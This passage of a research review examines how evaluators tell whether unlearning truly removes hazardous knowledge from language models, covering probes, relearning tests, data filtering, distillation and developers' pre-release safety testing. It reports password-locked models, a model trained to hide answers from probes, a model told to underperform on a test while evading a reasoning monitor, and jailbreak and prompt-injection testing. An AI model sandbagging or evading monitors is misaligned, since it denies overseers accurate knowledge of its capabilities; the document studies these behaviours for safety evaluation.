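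Frozen layers produce exactly the same activations as before for any input, so any information about the birthplaces that was in those activations must still be there, even if the model never gives the right city.

Unlearning can also damage a model, which could confuse the comparison. Kaleem therefore took each model at the first checkpoint where it named the forgotten cities at most 15% of the time, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the remembered people, and had a perplexity on ordinary text no more than 1.2 times that of the present model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

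### Which tests found the hidden facts

Every test gives each of the 48 forgotten people a score, and Kaleem compared the scores of two models using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a score picked at random from the first model is higher than one picked at random from the second, with ties counting as half. If a hidden model's scores are 3 and 5 and the never-taught model's are 1 and 4, the hidden model's score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the models. A value near 0 distinguishes them as well as a value near 1, because the first model's scores are then almost always lower.

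| Test | AUROC, hidden models against the never-taught model |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, original wording | 0.52–0.55 |
| Correct answers, new wording | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 |

For the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, as in the T and V test. A control run used people the model had never learned about. Comparing the never-taught models with each other gave values close to 0.5 for answers, probes and the logit lens, so random differences in training don't explain the high values in the table.

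The result for correct answers was poor partly because Kaleem had chosen checkpoints that rarely gave the right city. The reworded questions are a fairer test, but they did hardly any better. The good result for the logit lens is also less surprising given that it reads the middle layers, and in the hidden models most of those were exact copies of layers in a model that knew the facts. The study shows that these tests can find knowledge left in untouched layers, but they may not find knowledge hidden in other ways.

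One test failed the check because how far activations move is a poor guide to whether they still carry a fact. In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, Kaleem counted unlearning as specific to the forgotten facts if it moved the activations for forgotten people at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control group. LEACE, a mathematical method that removes everything a linear probe could use, did not meet this standard in GPT-2, although probes found nothing afterwards. One Qwen3 model whose knowledge was only hidden did meet it, even though 27 of its 28 layers were unchanged.

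A software error could also have produced a false finding of forgetting. An earlier version of the analysis gave GPT-2 the wrong position numbers for some prompts because of how the code padded shorter ones. The present model then scored only 38% on the forget-set birthplaces, even though it had not yet gone through any unlearning. After Kaleem fixed the error, it scored 100%.

### When probes and relearning disagree

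Kaleem then applied the tests to models unlearned in the normal way, with no layers frozen to keep the facts in place.

| Model | Linear probe | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 0.54–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61 and 0.69 |

These are again AUROC values against the never-taught model. Kaleem concludes that the probes detected the facts no better than in a model that never learned them, but that relearning was much faster than in such a model.

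For RMU, the probe and relearning results clearly disagree. A probe identified the forgotten cities 10% of the time, the same as for the never-taught model, but training on half of the people brought back many of the other people's cities. For NPO on Qwen3, the two ranges in the table overlap, and with only 48 people an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. Kaleem's case for NPO relies more on another scale, where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the present model. On this scale, the Qwen3 NPO models score between 0.01 and 0.11 with probes about three-quarters of the way through the network, and between 0.70 and 0.84 with relearning. Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable when the two endpoints are close together, and RMU's value of 3.2 on it is hard to interpret. The probe and relearning scores differ in the same direction in all five NPO runs, but the evidence is weaker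 than for RMU.

Both results can be right because a probe reads activations, while relearning also depends on what is in the weights. Suppose an early layer looks up a person's city, and a later layer multiplies the result by a number g. If unlearning sets g to 0, the activations after that point contain nothing about the city, so no probe there can find it. But the lookup is still in the weights. Training on a few people's cities raises g again, which restores everyone else's city too. In a real model, such a change would probably involve many weights. Kaleem similarly suggests that the unlearned weights may still be close to those of the model before unlearning, even when the activations no longer carry a linear signal of the facts.

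A probe that scores at chance therefore does not establish removal. The logit lens showed some trace of the facts in the RMU model, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its scores for the NPO models on Qwen3 were 0.32 to 0.42, lower than for the never-taught model.

### Answers less likely than ignorance would make them

Scores below those of a never-taught model suggest that unlearning has lowered the probability of the correct answer too far. Kaleem tested this by measuring the log-probability of the correct city in nats. Each nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7.

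The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, and the never-taught Qwen3 gave it −11.4. Guessing evenly among the 12 cities would have given −2.5, so both models must often have strongly favoured other answers. An evaluator who saw only the −9 might easily mistake it for suppression. But the unlearned models gave far lower values. The NPO versions of GPT-2 averaged −33 and −36 nats, and the hidden versions averaged −28 and −46. For every unlearned model, including the hidden ones, the AUROC against the never-taught model was between 0.10 and 0.17.

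Some of this over-suppression was general damage. Kaleem estimated how much from the 48 people no model had learned about. The table shows how far each model's log-probability for the correct city fell below the never-taught model's.

| Model | Drop for control people (nats) | Further drop for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, hidden | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 |
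| Qwen3, hidden | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 |

About two-thirds of the drop for NPO on GPT-2 affected everyone. The rest was specific to the forgotten people, and this specific drop was statistically clear for every model. A model that had never learned where someone was born would not be expected to make that particular city so unlikely. The low probability therefore contains information about the correct answer, so the knowledge does not count as removed under Deeb and Roger's definition.

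This test is easy to run because it needs only the model's output probabilities and a never-taught reference. But the size of the gap does not show how much knowledge is left. The RMU model had the smallest gap of all and was the easiest of the ordinary unlearned models to retrain. A developer could also adjust the output probabilities to match the reference without removing any knowledge.

These results come from tiny models and synthetic facts with one-token answers. The models learned the facts by fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may respond differently. Few models met the conditions for a fair comparison. Gradient difference never met them, RMU barely met them and only on Qwen3, and most of the NPO runs on Qwen3 qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit from 1.2 to 1.35. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one of the three never-taught versions, so the study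 doesn't show how much relearning varies between models with no knowledge of the facts.

### Judging removal without a reference

Most developers don't have a version of their model that was never taught the harmful capability. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether an evaluator could work without one. They taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, with five runs of each, and trained a matching reference without the forget set for every run. They could then check whether methods that didn't use the reference gave correct results.

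Like Kaleem, Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO tended to make forgotten facts much less likely than the retrained reference did. Kaleem cites a different figure from their paper as evidence of this, a loss gap of 2.82 nats, but it shows the opposite, because a lower loss means that the model finds the fact more likely. Those models matched the reference on the wordings used in training but still knew the facts when Yang and Yeung rephrased the questions. Between 77% and 87% of the models from methods that train directly on the forgotten text, including gradient ascent and NPO, failed a test with new wordings. An evaluator should therefore test for over-suppression and leftover knowledge separately, since the same model may be too unlikely to give an answer under one wording and too likely under another.

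One test for leftover knowledge compares facts the model was meant to forget with similar facts it never learned. For each fact, the test measures how much the model's loss has changed since before it learned any of them. The model fails if its loss on the facts it was meant to forget is clearly too low by comparison. On models whose state was known, the test rejected the one that still knew the facts in all 45 runs and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

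The number of facts limits what such a test can show. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest p-value a ranking test can give is

1 / C(m + n, m).

With four unlearned facts and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once, so a model needed a p-value of 0.05/20, or 1/400, to fail. No model could have failed, however much it remembered. Using 16 never-learned facts lowered the minimum to 1/4,845, and 498 of the 820 unlearned models then failed. Passing still did not prove removal, because only 28% of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

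Yang and Yeung also built a model to fool the tests. They took a model with all its knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers it was meant to have forgotten before it chose a token. In 12 of 45 runs, this model passed every test that used only its outputs. Yang and Yeung note that detecting the suppression would require relearning or access to the model's internals.

Another problem arises when a model can infer the forgotten facts from the remaining data. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions. An evaluator who expected a loss of 8 would conclude that even the retrained model remembered the authors. The test therefore rejected every unlearned TOFU model. Yang and Yeung prove a more general limit. A retrained model may be able to infer a fact in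 one situation but not in another that looks the same to the evaluator. Under their assumptions, no rule based on what the evaluator can see will pick an acceptable model in both.

A retrained reference isn't exact either, so small differences from a single reference mean little. When Yang and Yeung retrained the same reference several times, the loss on individual facts often shifted by several tenths of a nat. In the typical family, the loss on one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 nats.

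### Password-locked models

Researchers have also built larger models with a known hidden capability. A password-locked model performs well only if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise acts less capable than it is. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) installed four kinds of lock in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Every model stayed accurate when text in the prompt switched the lock off, showing that it still had the capability.

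An earlier benchmark found that fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but changing the activations could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reversed the second finding, which had resulted from the choice of technique. It recorded how the unlocking password changed a model's activations, added that difference at a few layers, and recovered as much as fine-tuning did without changing any weights. *Activation Flow* (2026) used a few correct answers instead of activations from the unlocked state, and opened two locks that the earlier approach could not.

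Password-locked models are useful for finding tests that are too weak, but less useful for showing that a test will work after unlearning. The lock has to leave the capability working so that the password can restore it, while unlearning has no such requirement and may leave the knowledge in a form that is harder to find.

### Whether RMU conceals or erases

That difference affects how to interpret *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), which uses a kind of probe for multiple-choice questions. The method takes questions the model is known to answer correctly and finds the average difference between the model's activations for the right option and for the wrong ones. On a new question, it picks the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of that difference.

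The method identified the right option for 93% of the questions whose answers a password-locked model suppressed, and for 90% in a model with the Circuit Breakers defence. It was right for around 30% of questions whose answers the models had never learned. After RMU unlearning, its accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for never-learned questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to 38% after NPO unlearning. Unlearning was less complete in Zephyr, where accuracy was 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO.

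Dingeto counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. Dingeto therefore classifies RMU and NPO as erasure, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* also describes RMU as robust, based on tests with prompt attacks and probes.

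But Łucki and colleagues had already restored an RMU model's full score by changing only its activations, and had recovered most of the lost score by adding a prefix to the prompt. RMU on Zephyr therefore fails Dingeto's criterion for erasure, at least on multiple-choice questions. The criterion also depends on how hard the evaluator tries, because a capability counts as erased until someone finds a prompt that brings it back.

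*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* suggests why a probe might miss this knowledge. It finds that RMU works mainly by flooding the activations with "junk" when a hazardous topic comes up. A probe that reads those activations could fail even if the layers that store the facts are largely intact. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the knowledge. The rest may be harder to reach or may be gone.

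Shankar and colleagues set a stricter standard, with three levels of forgetting. At the first, only the outputs change. At the second, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. At the third, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain the knowledge, and even an attacker with full access to the weights cannot recover it. RMU does not reach the third level.

A probe can find nothing even when the model still has the knowledge. Dingeto trained a model to hide its answers from both the user and the probe. The probe then did no better than it did on questions the model didn't know, but with the right trigger in the prompt, the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly.

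## Models that never learned the material

Most of the never-taught reference models described so far were small or had missed only some invented facts. To see how a larger model behaves when it has never learned real material, researchers have to train one from scratch with that material left out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights.

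### Filtering the training text

Filtering the training text took up to two stages. The first stage flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. On a labelled test set, this stage caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared some of them.

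The strong filter used only the list and discarded every suspect document. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which had more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice. Filtering took only 0.83% as much computation as training, even with the classifier in both phases.

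| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the third row, the evaluator measures the probability of each of the four answers without showing the model the other options, adjusts for length, and takes the highest as the model's choice. Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

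Filtering did little harm to general ability. The model trained on weakly filtered data has a higher average than the unfiltered model, mostly because it scored seven points higher on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused that gain. The paper also gives two scores for the unfiltered model on this test, 47.1% and 51.9%, so differences of a few points mean little.

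### Why real absence does not score 25%

The first row helps fill a gap in WMDP, which came without a baseline from models never taught the material. Models that had seen almost none of the hazardous material still answered about 40% of the questions correctly. Much of this is probably test-taking skill, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the questions, so O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of the second row.

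A score near 25% on the full benchmark is therefore a poor target for unlearning. The unlearned versions of Zephyr and Llama 3 8B in earlier sections scored between 24% and 30%, well below these filtered models, although both started out knowing more. A model that had only lost the hazardous facts should still be able to spot a suspiciously long answer, so scores that low suggest that unlearning disrupted how the models answer. Subtracting 25 points is also too small a correction for guessing on this benchmark.

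The filtered models are an imperfect reference because the filter missed some documents and a few of the models' correct answers may reflect real knowledge. However, unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain their lower scores. Extra training on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each.

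### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material missing from their training by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. For comparison, they applied the Circuit Breakers defence to the unfiltered model after training, both alone and with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it.

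The filtered models resisted every attack better than these safeguards did, except one that altered the models' activations while they answered multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. They note that earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text separates suppression from absence more clearly. The text was unrelated to hazardous biology, but training on it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, and the hazardous knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores did not change, because those models had little hazardous knowledge to recover.

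The 10,000-step result is less reliable as a measure of what a determined attacker could do. All the fine-tuning runs used one learning rate, and O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably work better. Each run took about 34 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to pretrain one model. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

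The researchers also tried adding false statements about hazardous biology to the training text, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

### The cost of teaching a model

Any capable model will learn the material if someone trains it on enough of the right text. A filtered model already has the grammar, the general biology and much of the vocabulary, so it only has to learn the missing facts. "Can this model learn it?" is therefore not a useful test of removal. A better measure is the cost of teaching it, compared with the cost for a model that never knew:

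relative cost = (tokens the tested model needs) / (tokens a never-taught model needs),

where both must reach the same score and the evaluator uses the best training settings for each. A value well below 1 suggests leftover knowledge, and a value near 1 is what absence should look like.

How thoroughly a capability seems to have been removed depends heavily on how little of the material the reference model learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, either discarding whole documents or hiding only the medical tokens inside them. At the largest size, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach normal performance on medical text as a model unlearned with RMU, and the model trained with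 hidden tokens needed 13 times as many.

The gap probably arises because document filters leave stray medical phrases in ordinary documents. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional quotations in English web pages. With the medical tokens hidden, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Both factors grew with model size.

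The filtered models could still recognise medical text. When Rathi and Radford taught the models to refuse health questions, the filtered model trained with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the ordinary requests. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about.

### Harder to teach than a fresh model

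The relative cost can also be far above 1. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model then needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Tokens hidden | Filtered, with gradient ascent |
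|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, teaching the model the material took about 20 times as many tokens after gradient ascent as after filtering alone, but this was still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

The filtered models' figures are far lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, cannot hold all the medicine in a large training set, so a model that catches up after reading so little has probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical articles more than their content. On medical questions, gradient ascent's advantage over hiding tokens had disappeared by the end of a longer attack on the two largest models.

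A high relative cost doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, either. Gradient ascent uses the removed documents, so the final weights could still contain information about the facts in those documents. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models hold more or less medical knowledge than filtered ones.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets aside some of a model's weights and lets the dangerous text change only those. It also trains the model to handle ordinary text with those weights switched off. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

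Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts is harder in a finished model, because the knowledge is already spread through the other weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable parts to a pretrained model and tries to move the knowledge into them. Restricting which weights could change left the score for knowledge in the original parts at 68.4%, because it didn't remove what they already held. Additional training to remove that knowledge lowered the score to 64.3%.

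### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to show that a model's outputs can be a poor guide to what is in its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until its outputs almost matched. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

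The training objective explains the difference. At each position in the text, the student minimises

Σ p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)],

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Only the teacher's probabilities appear in this sum. If the teacher knows Korean but the knowledge never affects those probabilities, nothing pushes a fresh student to acquire it. A student that already knows Korean can match the teacher by changing how it uses that knowledge, and the rest can stay in its weights.

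Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had unlearned Korean, and ran a similar test with models that had to forget multiplication and division. New students relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Students of poor teachers resisted relearning less well. In the arithmetic test, one such teacher, trained with RMU, still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to keep.

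Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried a partly reset student, with weights

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its size. A larger α erases more of the old model, so the student resists relearning better but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

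The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly reset models relearned WMDP material more slowly, but their MMLU scores fell by about five points, and the overall trade-off was similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues used an α of only 0.25, because the model did not recover from larger values. At 0.6, the value used in their main comparison on the small models, its MMLU score ended at 25%, which is what guessing would produce. They attribute the poor recovery to too little training, since they could train on only 0.015% as many tokens as Gemma's original pretraining used.

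Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined the weights of two-layer networks that recognise logical rules. Gradient ascent hid a rule but left its pattern in the weights almost unchanged. In distilled networks, the pattern was gone. When they retrained the networks on all the original data, including the hidden rule, the gradient ascent networks typically recovered the rule within nine passes. None of the distilled networks recovered it in 60, although training them on the hidden rule alone brought it back in about 17.

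### When hidden knowledge does pass to the student

Several later results show that a student can learn things its training text does not appear to contain. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a student that shares its teacher's base weights can inherit the teacher's traits from unrelated text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends this to a learned skill. The researchers trained a teacher on a number-prediction task, then removed digits, and any words used in the task's prompt, from its other outputs. A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for the remaining text still learned the task well enough to beat a simple linear formula, but a student trained only on the text did not.

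But withholding the probabilities may not be enough. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers trained on a science benchmark raised every student's scores, even when the student saw only number sequences that its teacher had written.

The last two studies used teachers that had been deliberately taught the capability, whereas an unlearned teacher has been trained to hide it, so these results do not refute Lee and colleagues. They do suggest that a fresh student is safer than a partly reset one, which keeps some of its teacher's weights. A student could also copy an unlearned teacher's abnormally low probabilities for correct answers, which are a clue to those answers. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling from a model damaged by gradient ascent led to poor forgetting and a large loss of general knowledge.

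### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt.

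Removing knowledge from a model's weights cannot stop it from answering when the prompt contains the answer or a search tool finds the right document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model gives its user limited help, since the user could run the same search. That is convincing for a single fact, as in their test, where the abstract made the answer obvious, but less convincing for a model that can find and combine hundreds of papers.

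### Working it out from general science

A strong enough model that knows general chemistry and biology might work out part of what a filter removed from its training data, as Barez and colleagues warned. Similarly, someone who has never learned multiplication can still find 6 × 7 by adding seven six times. The model might deduce why a method fails and what to try instead, but not the result of a particular experiment, which depends on what happened in the laboratory.

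If an unlearned model and a reference model that never learned the material can both reason their way to the answer, the unlearned model passes the comparison but is still dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* cannot show how likely this is, because its models were far less capable than frontier models, were not trained as chatbots and answered one question at a time.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. They suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to try to fulfil a harmful request.

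An evaluator can reasonably say that a set of facts is absent from a model if, compared with a model that was never taught them, it does no better on questions whose answers are hard to guess and needs about as much training to learn the facts. To say that a capability is absent, the evaluator would also have to show that the model fails at the whole task even with relevant documents, a search tool and plenty of time to reason.

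## What developers and evaluators test before release

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside a new model. The results can support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or the separate claim that safeguards make the capability hard for users to reach.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. A "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, performed well below the level needed, which suggests that Opus 5 lacks the capability. The fully trained version refused, but this shows only that the safeguard worked in that test, because a model that could run such a campaign well might also refuse.

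### Capability tests without refusals

Refusals are especially weak evidence that a capability has been removed when a company offers one model with two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mythos may therefore answer a question about a virus that Fable refuses.

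Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its danger thresholds at the capability levels where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so a model can't stay below a threshold just by refusing. But this definition doesn't specify how Google's testers should handle refusals, and that choice can determine the result.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates a model as "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skills on Astra and set a threshold for each from the performance of human experts. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

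| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct, and two when they did not. OpenAI treats it as High.

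The third test has 60 questions with four options each. A score of 63.3% means 38 correct answers, and OpenAI added another 16 that the model had refused or not fully answered. If Astra knew none of those 16 and guessed, it would get about four right, for a score of 70%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its accuracy figures. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, but it assumes the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. The 80% threshold falls within this range, so the test can't show whether Astra is above or below it.

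Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it can make a model that refuses more often look more capable. Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large increases in Astra's scores to safety training.

A helpful-only version avoids this problem. OpenAI used one for the biology tests linked to its higher "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat. On one test, which asked for the effects of mutations on a human protein, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On another, about how coronaviruses enter cells, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The scores hardly changed without refusals, so refusals do not explain why Astra fell short of the thresholds.

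These results are evidence about capability, but the tests are only proxies for designing a threat. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and describes all its capability results as a lower bound.

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose without refusing to answer. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide a capability when instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted. Fine-tuning is a useful check because it has brought out hidden capabilities in password-locked models.

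### How many attempts developers report

The number of attempts varies by test. For the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reports one attempt per question on three of the biology tests and the consensus of 32 answers on the fourth, tacit knowledge. Consensus measures what a model gets right reliably and can hide what it gets right only occasionally, whereas ASR@k counts even a single success in k attempts. If a model gave the right answer 10 times out of 32 and the same wrong answer 22 times, its consensus score on that question would be zero.

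The cybersecurity tests give more credit for occasional success. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. The number of scenarios solved at least once matters more when an attacker can check whether an attack worked and try again.

OpenAI also tests safeguards with repeated attempts. In its tests with attackers that adapt over several messages, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Its score is therefore 1 − ASR@n, where ASR@n is the rate at which at least one of n attempts succeeds. The security firm Gray Swan used a similar measure for prompt injection on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

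Fifteen attempts are far more informative than one, but a determined attacker can make thousands. If all 15 answers to a given request were clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, by the same calculation that gives 3% for 100 clean answers.

### Testing the safeguards

Through Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted cybersecurity defenders, Astra completed 92% of requests to build a working demonstration of a software flaw. The same model completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards. The 2.4% is a good result for the safeguards, but it greatly understates what Astra can do.

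OpenAI tests the safeguards in layers, starting with the model without the classifiers that check conversations in the finished product. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, Astra refused 98.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

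The wording of a product's system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, can also change the results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The same model may run without those instructions when accessed through an API, so a refusal rate measured in one product may not hold for another.

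SecureBio tested Astra's capability and safeguards separately. It tested capability on versions without OpenAI's production classifiers, including a helpful-only version, and safeguards on a protected configuration. The protected configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. SecureBio has noted that answers which aren't refusals vary a good deal in risk, so the 17% of harmful requests that weren't refused did not necessarily produce dangerous help.

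OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked material that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model kept. That second check guards against counting an attack that makes the model comply but leaves its answers too muddled to be useful. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

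These searches support the claim that misusing Astra takes considerable effort. One part of the automated testing took about 200,000 processor-hours, and OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. But OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests. The tests are not evidence that Astra lacks the capability, and OpenAI doesn't claim this about cybersecurity, where it rates Astra as Critical.

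### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and no company can ban the user's account. The model is still trained to refuse, but the user can remove that training by fine-tuning. The published model's refusal rate therefore applies only when users leave the model unchanged. To estimate what a malicious user could do, a developer has to attack the model before releasing it.

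In 2025, OpenAI tried to make one of its open-weight gpt-oss language models as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It called this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be good at the tasks. For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning on problems related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

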